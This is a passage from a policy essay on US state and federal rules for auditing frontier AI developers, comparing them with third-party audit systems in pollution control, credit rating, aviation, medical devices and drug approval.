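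One part of the Act looks like a licence. From 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate one of these models in Illinois without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but nothing about test results. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of any covered company's revenue.

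New York has a nearly identical filing rule. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with the same maximum penalties as in Illinois. The governor signed the law in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Earlier drafts required a third-party audit but the final law does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A new office in the state's financial regulator can add reporting requirements later.

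Illinois also bars developers from punishing safety staff who tell state or federal authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a catastrophic risk or a violation. The list of recipients doesn't include outside evaluators or auditors, so this part of the Act might not protect an employee in Korbak's position, in a dispute over what he told METR. According to MultiState, New York dropped its whistleblower protections along with the audit.

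### California's register and its verification organisations

California has two new laws about the people who do the auditing. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both in September 2026.

From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law to register first with the state's Government Operations Agency. Applicants submit their contact details, qualifications, methods and a description of up to 500 words (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They don't have to pass an examination. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, and it must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

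Registered auditors can't audit their own work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had a significant role at the client in the matter being audited. The rule is weaker for auditors who go to work for a client. An early version of the bill barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bars it only during the audit, so an auditor could accept a job at Brackwater as soon as its audit ends. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

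The auditor's report must list any material gaps in the evidence, which helps readers tell an unresolved question from a pass. However, the law doesn't require the auditor to give the report to anyone except the client.

SB 813 goes beyond registration by creating a title, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. By 2028 the agency must write criteria for awarding the title and procedures for suspending or withdrawing it. In its application, an auditor proposes the tests, measurements and methods it will use. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text.

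This falls well short of a licence to certify models. The law doesn't tell the agency to set a maximum level of risk, so certified models have no state standard to meet. Nor does a developer have to hire a verification organisation before releasing anything. The law makes knowledgeable evaluators easier to find but doesn't require companies to give them access, although State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, has told audiences that AI companies are "going to be evaluated by folks that understand the process".

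The state could still require companies that build the most powerful systems to accept embedded evaluators. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Newsom asked a group of experts to report in November 2026 on whether it should. He also asked whether the state should define an adequate audit.

### Federal access and voluntary promises

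The US government asks developers for early access to their models under *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It asks for a month with advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month is enough for quick automated tests but would be tight for a full uplift study.

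The review is voluntary, and its details were still secret three months later. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and its allies urged Trump to publish the review's framework. Without it, outsiders can't tell what the reviewers look for or what happens if they find it.

On 29 September Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord gives the government no legal means of stopping a company from releasing a model after a bad report from its auditor.

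Congress could make some of this compulsory. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the FRONTIER Act would put testing requirements into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, supports the bill, and his Democratic colleague Ted Lieu called for a committee vote in September. A requirement to test is different from a requirement to obtain approval. Amodei's proposal of 30 November would give the government power to block the release of unsafe models.

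A developer could comply with a federal law instead of the Illinois one if the federal law required audits at least as strict as Illinois' and had similar rules on incidents.

### Should governments license private certifiers?

SB 813 grew out of a more ambitious 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic for governments to license private regulators for AI. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a non-profit that promotes a similar scheme, as the bill's source.

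In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl summarises the common plan. The government sets outcome-based safety standards, such as a limit on how much a model may help an attacker, and licenses organisations to check whether developers meet them. Developers that choose to take part must get a certificate from one of these organisations, and in return receive some protection from lawsuits. An organisation can lose its licence if it certifies models that don't meet the standards.

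This division of labor is attractive because each party does what it is best placed to do. Elected governments decide how much risk is acceptable, and specialists work out how to measure it. Competition gives certifiers a reason to invent better or cheaper tests, and the government doesn't have to employ all the experts itself. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, also hopes the division will "insulate the facts" from politics.

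Scholl doubts this last point. The evidence that vaccines are safe hasn't kept them out of politics, and he sees no reason why AI tests would fare better. His main objection is that developers choose and pay the certifier, so a certifier that is quick, cheap and barely strict enough will win customers from a careful one. He compares this with the credit-rating agencies that banks paid to rate their products before the 2008 financial crisis.

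Customers won't necessarily push for strict certification. A home buyer wants a strict fire code because a fire could hurt them. But a company buying an AI model may prefer a lenient certifier if stricter checks would remove useful features and most of the danger falls on other people. Scholl also expects penalties to be weak, noting that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of only $745,000.

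The obvious answer to Scholl is the threat of losing the licence, but how well that threat works depends on how soon the government notices leniency. Suppose a licence is worth $50 million to a certifier, and leniency brings in an extra $3 million a year. If the harm takes ten years to appear and there is then a 50% chance of losing the licence, the certifier gains $30 million and expects to lose only $25 million. If the government instead rechecks some certificates every year and has a 10% chance of catching leniency each time, the expected loss is $5 million a year, which is more than the gain. So the plan could work if the government can recheck the certifiers' work, but the government would then need much of the expertise that the plan was supposed to spare it from hiring.

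Assigning certifiers at random would stop developers from choosing lenient ones. Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. That seems too strong, because certifiers could compete for cases without competing for developers' approval. The government could give each certifier a model with a known weakness, then assign more cases to those that find it. Certifiers would still have a reason to improve their tests, but only for the kinds of weakness the government thinks to include.

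The way evaluators are paid could also change. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool money for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Companies would still control access, however. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on both auditor laws, said evaluators had told her they have to be careful because they want companies to "let us back in".

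There is less agreement on whether to make certification compulsory. In a voluntary scheme, a developer with a dangerous model can stay out. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent testing for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only because the law demands it. Both could be right, since a legal minimum may discourage careful companies from doing more than it requires, but it is the only one of these options that binds a company that would otherwise do nothing.

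### What a certificate is worth in court

The legal protection offered by SB 813 shrank as the bill moved through the legislature. According to the history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the first version would have had the Attorney General designate private certifiers for three years at a time. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured party showed otherwise. The model had to be certified at the time of the injury, so if the certifier withdrew the certificate, the developer would have lost this protection for later injuries.

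Later versions dropped the presumption. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* describes a mid-2026 version that still included assessments against an "advanced safety standard", but the final law omits these too. It makes an audit under a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

Suppose an attacker uses Brackwater's certified model to shut down a hospital, and the hospital sues Brackwater for negligence. Under either version of the law, the hospital would have to prove carelessness. Under the first version, the certificate would also have counted as proof of care until the hospital produced evidence against it, such as records of nine failed uplift studies that Brackwater had hidden. Brackwater would hold those records. Under the final law, the jury hears about the audit and decides how much it matters.

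The other regimes offer less legal protection. An EU certificate lets a provider sell its system, but the AI Act doesn't make the certificate a defence against claims for damages. Cooley warns developers that audit findings in Illinois could become evidence against them.

Strong protection would encourage developers to take part, but it would also make a lenient certifier more valuable. Suppose Brackwater faces a 10% chance of a $500 million lawsuit that it would lose 40% of the time. If a certificate cut its chance of losing to 20%, the certificate would be worth 0.1 × 0.2 × $500 million = $10 million, ten times the price of a $1 million audit. If it cut the chance only to 35%, it would be worth $2.5 million. The reasoning of Bates and colleagues implies that a bigger reward for passing calls for a lower rate of false approvals. A legislature that wants to restore the presumption would therefore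 need much tighter control over certifiers than SB 813 provides.

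## What separation achieved in other industries

Nobody has measured whether random assignment or independent payment makes AI evaluators more accurate. Other industries have tried both, and some have added inspections of the auditors or approval by a regulator. The best evidence is a field experiment on pollution audits in India. Most of the other studies compare companies or periods that already differed, so other causes are harder to rule out.

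### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, ordered highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollution.

Under the system's formal safeguards, auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Yet auditors, plants and the regulator all considered the reports unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while a proper one at a textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

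Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities to the new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
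| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, by lot |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat checks | None that affected auditors | 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Dust readings that auditors put just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit in repeat checks | 19% | 14% |

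For the repeat checks, engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. Near the end of the experiment, they also checked a sample of plants under the old system without warning the auditors. The last two rows of the table come from this final round. In those rows, "just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors under the old system had apparently invented many readings that were low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious.

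Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the legal limits was 29 percentage points higher in auditors' reports under the old system than in the repeat checks. The new system reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. Better auditors therefore don't explain the change.

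About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research network to which the four researchers belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

This estimate is less certain than the one for false reports. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations, and a few very dirty plants under the old system account for much of the effect. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because the plants with those readings had a record of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

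The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator rarely took strong action against smaller violations, so accurate reports gave other plants much less reason to clean up. When its own inspectors found pollution at less than 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

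Penalties for AI developers are weak by comparison, so an accurate report on a dangerous model might change much less.

### Why the experiment can't identify the best rule

Every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and repeat checks at the same time, and the bonus a year later. The experiment therefore shows that the package worked, but not how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues write that their sample was too small to test the parts separately.

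They also had reasons to think that some parts would fail on their own. If a central pool pays auditors but plants still choose them, lenient auditors get more work. With repeat checks but no random assignment, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Auditors who are randomly assigned but paid less than the measurements cost have a reason to skip them. If their pay rises but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money without doing the measurements.

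The accuracy bonus provides some evidence about the separate effects. Under it, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. When the bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. But the bonus started for everyone in the new system at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused the rise.

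Repeat checks also seem to have mattered. Late in the experiment, auditors reported more accurately at plants in the old system if someone had recently rechecked one of their other clients there. It is easy to see why a 20% check rate might deter cheating. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has an independent 20% chance of a repeat check, the chance that at least one is checked is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

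Automated AI tests can be repeated more exactly than pollution readings, because pollution varies from day to day and a stored version of a model doesn't change. A second team could repeat one in five of these tests under nearly identical conditions if the developer gave it access to the same version and settings. Repeating an uplift study would be much more expensive, and two honest teams could disagree about what counts as "substantial help", whereas auditors in Gujarat had a number to measure and a legal limit to compare it with.

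Gujarat also had far more auditors to choose from than a lottery for assigning AI auditors would. In the first year, 42 firms worked in the sample, and more auditors were interested in the new system than it could use.

The regulator kept the main reforms, including random assignment and a predetermined fee, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. J-PAL reports that software has assigned auditors across the state since 2015 so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. But the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who recheck auditors' work might eventually collude with them. The researchers estimate costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

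India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 also assign audits randomly, according to TaxTMI. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the rules still need a central or pooled fee, so that a company doesn't pay its auditor directly. The Gujarat results can't show how much this omission matters, because no plant in the experiment had random assignment without central payment.

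### Who pays for credit ratings

A credit-rating agency grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors paid the large US agencies for their ratings until the early 1970s, when the agencies began charging the companies and governments that issue the bonds.

Moody's made the change four years before Standard & Poor's (S&P). Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, in July 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

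The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year. Ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade. A general change in the economy would not easily explain this pattern, and the comparison with Moody's also makes that explanation less likely.

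Ratings can rise without becoming less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same change and found that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default once issuers paid them. More optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits later. The paper suggests that issuers give an agency more non-public information when they have a contract with it. Both studies could be right if payment made agencies both friendlier to issuers and better informed.

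A developer's contract with an evaluator provides access to internal records as well as money. A reform that removes company money from AI evaluation by ending these contracts would need to guarantee that access in some other way.

Later studies disagree about whether issuer-paid or investor-paid rating agencies are better. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) found that Moody's, which issuers pay, was slower to identify default risk than Rapid Ratings, which subscribers pay. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Differences between individual agencies were evidently large enough to outweigh any general effect of who pays.

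Changing who pays for a credit rating helps only if the new payer wants an accurate one, and investors sometimes don't. US insurers must hold more capital against poorly rated bonds, so an insurer that wants a risky bond with a high return benefits from a generous rating. Oxford Law Blogs' *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2022) summarises evidence that Egan-Jones rates higher-yielding bonds more favourably, especially the kinds that insurers usually buy. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes a study in which participants acted as raters and the paying client's position biased their ratings. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the result.

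A rater's owners can also give it a conflict of interest. Two shareholders together held about 23.5% of Moody's between 2001 and 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's rated important companies in those shareholders' portfolios more favourably than S&P did. The effect was greater when the shareholders' stake in the company was larger or had been held longer. AI evaluators' published rules mostly cover shares their staff own. If evaluators become businesses with outside investors, readers will also need to know what else those investors own.

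The most encouraging result comes from *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality* (Xia, 2014), which compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began rating it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk, even though issuers still paid S&P. Egan-Jones may have chosen companies that were about to attract more attention anyway, so the comparison is weaker evidence than one with randomly assigned coverage. Still, it suggests that an AI company could keep the evaluator it pays and the public could benefit from a second one funded by someone else, provided that both get enough access to judge the same claim.

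### Car inspectors who compete for customers

In many places, drivers must have their cars' exhaust tested but can choose which private garage does it. A driver mostly wants to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in the choice.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The comparison is observational, so garages in crowded areas may differ in other ways, but fear of losing customers is a likely reason for the higher pass rates.

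Competition for customers made the garages' service more lenient. Honest garages could do little in response because regulation limited their ability to compete on price.

An earlier study by Pierce and Snyder, *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, followed inspectors who worked at several garages. The same person passed more cars at a lenient garage than at a strict one, and the change was immediate. The auditors in Gujarat likewise reported differently under two systems. Hiring people of good character is therefore a weak substitute for changing what their employer rewards.

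AI evaluators don't yet compete on this scale, but Scholl expects that licensed certifiers will, with the same result. Most of the harm seems to come from letting the driver choose, and random assignment removes that choice.

### Inspecting the auditors of public companies

US companies still choose and pay the accountants who audit their books. According to Tech Policy Press, Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, had earned millions in consulting fees from Enron before it collapsed in 2001. After the collapse, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise auditors, but still let companies choose and pay them. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US markets regulator testified in favour of requiring companies to rotate auditors, but Congress didn't adopt the requirement.

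The PCAOB's inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and read the working papers behind them. They visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

Foreign auditors provide a natural comparison because some governments, including China's, long refused to let in inspectors from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and reported serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had not differed in these ways before inspections began.

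These measures are indirect. A bankruptcy warning is useful only if the company is in danger, and an auditor who fears an inspector may issue too many warnings. There was no equivalent here of the repeat pollution readings taken in Gujarat. But the result suggests that checking auditors' work can improve it even while their clients pay them.

Inspection also drove firms out of the market. DeFond and Lennox found in 2011 that, after the reforms, more than 600 firms with fewer than 100 listed clients had stopped auditing listed companies. The firms that left tended to be of lower quality than those that stayed. An industry with thousands of auditors can withstand such losses, but AI evaluation has only a handful of specialist groups, and losing even two good ones to paperwork would be serious.

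A supervisor may also hesitate to punish firms it can't replace. Scholl notes that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. The same problem could arise if only three groups were able to test a model for dangerous hacking skills.

AI evaluation has no body with the PCAOB's powers, and nobody routinely inspects an evaluator's files to check whether the evidence supports the published conclusion. METR disclosed its own errors in the Hugging Face investigation, but a less candid evaluator could choose not to disclose similar ones.

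### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both crashes, faulty data from a single sensor led software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an aircraft design may fly, but it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer. At Boeing, employees known as authorised representatives acted for the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries. This programme had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw them had around 45.

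The September 2020 final report of the US House transport committee describes crucial evidence that did not reach the regulator. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some authorised representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

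Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development. The version FAA staff first learned about could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, and the final version could move it by 2.5 degrees. An international panel that reviewed the certification for the FAA concluded in 2019 that the agency had not been adequately aware of how MCAS worked. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the FAA had formal authority to refuse but lacked real authority, because it didn't know what there was to refuse.

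Boeing was under commercial pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, and the people checking its work depended on it for their careers. In a 2016 internal survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. The survey doesn't prove that pressure kept any particular employee silent about MCAS, since some may not have understood its importance.

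Delegation has an advantage because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA. Congress kept it after the crashes, but a law passed in December 2020 gave the FAA a say in which of the manufacturers' employees could act on its behalf, protected contact between those employees and FAA staff, and made it illegal for managers to interfere with the employees' work. The law also required the FAA to check assumptions about pilot behavior before delegating certain safety-critical work.

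Most AI companies don't have a regulator that could delegate such power to them. Evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI, unlike Boeing's representatives, are not employed by the company they evaluate. But they have the same problem as the FAA if nobody tells them about a test that went badly, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may have made that more likely.

### The PIP breast implants

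The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received them. A British expert group found in 2012 that PIP implants were roughly two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, but it found no evidence that the gel caused long-term harm to health.

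PIP had a valid European certificate. Its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, had examined PIP's quality system and made eight announced visits to its factory between 1998 and 2008. According to a 2017 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected in that period.

French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010. A certifier might have found it years earlier by comparing PIP's purchases of medical gel with the number of implants it sold, or by cutting open an implant from a hospital's stock. Paperwork that PIP prepared for an announced visit couldn't have revealed the fraud.

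The easiest missing safeguard to identify is a check of the real product. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, but an auditor chosen by lot could have missed the fraud just as easily if it had announced its visits and looked only at the files. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

The Court of Justice held that, under the earlier rules, a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records. It did have to act if it had evidence that a device might not comply. EU rules now require notified bodies to make unannounced visits to the makers of devices they certify at least once every five years, and to test samples.

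The ISO/IEC 42001 certificates that AI companies hold also cover procedures, not products. An evaluator could do the equivalent of taking an implant from a hospital by buying ordinary access to Brackwater's model under another name and repeating the tests. If the results differed from those on the version Brackwater had supplied, the evaluator would have reason to ask why. Access costs little for models on public sale, but this check isn't possible for models that a company uses only internally.

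### Drug approval

Drug regulation goes furthest in separating who makes the decision from who produces the evidence. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States designs and pays for most of the trials, but only the FDA can approve the drug, so the company can't take it to another US regulator. The company pays the FDA's application fee whatever the result.

Published research on drugs and devices still tends to favour the companies that sponsor it. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, combined the findings of 75 earlier papers. Studies sponsored by the maker of a drug or device were 27% more likely to report favourable results than studies with other funding, and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions.

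Company-sponsored trials may get better results partly because companies test better products, since they have little reason to pay for a trial they expect to fail. But a sponsor can also compare its drug with a weak alternative or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. The reviewers found that standard checks of a study's methods didn't explain the difference in results. An AI safety reviewer who sees only a well-written report of an uplift study could miss similar problems.

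Turner and colleagues showed in 2008 that a regulator can see trial results that journal readers can't. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*, they compared FDA reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the published versions. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of these. Of the other 36, which the FDA judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only 3 were presented as negative or questionable.

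A doctor who read everything published would have thought 48 of 51 trials, or 94%, had succeeded, but in the FDA's files the share was 51%. The published trials also overstated the drugs' effects by about a third on average.

The comparison was possible because the FDA had the trial plans as well as the results, so its reviewers could see if a company emphasised a different outcome from the one it had promised to measure. The agency also receives data on individual patients, so its statisticians can rerun a company's analysis, account for missing patients differently, or look for harms that the summary left out. The European Medicines Agency has traditionally relied more on companies' analyses and began a pilot with raw data only in 2022.

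The study of antidepressants shows that the complete file and the public record can give very different impressions of the same drug. It doesn't measure how many bad approvals regulators prevent by reviewing raw data. As far as anyone has reported, no regulator has tested this by reviewing half its applications with the data and half without.

The FDA can still make a decision that many experts reject. In November 2020, 11 outside advisers voted on whether the one successful trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab could serve as primary evidence that it worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. The agency approved the drug the following June anyway, relying on the drug's effect on a protein in the brain. But everyone could see the disagreement because the advisers had met and voted in public.

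For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a regulator that knew about every uplift study before it began, received each participant's results and the full logs, and could rerun the analysis. METR has had parts of this access at Anthropic, and the European Commission can demand other parts, but developers can release a model without approval from either.
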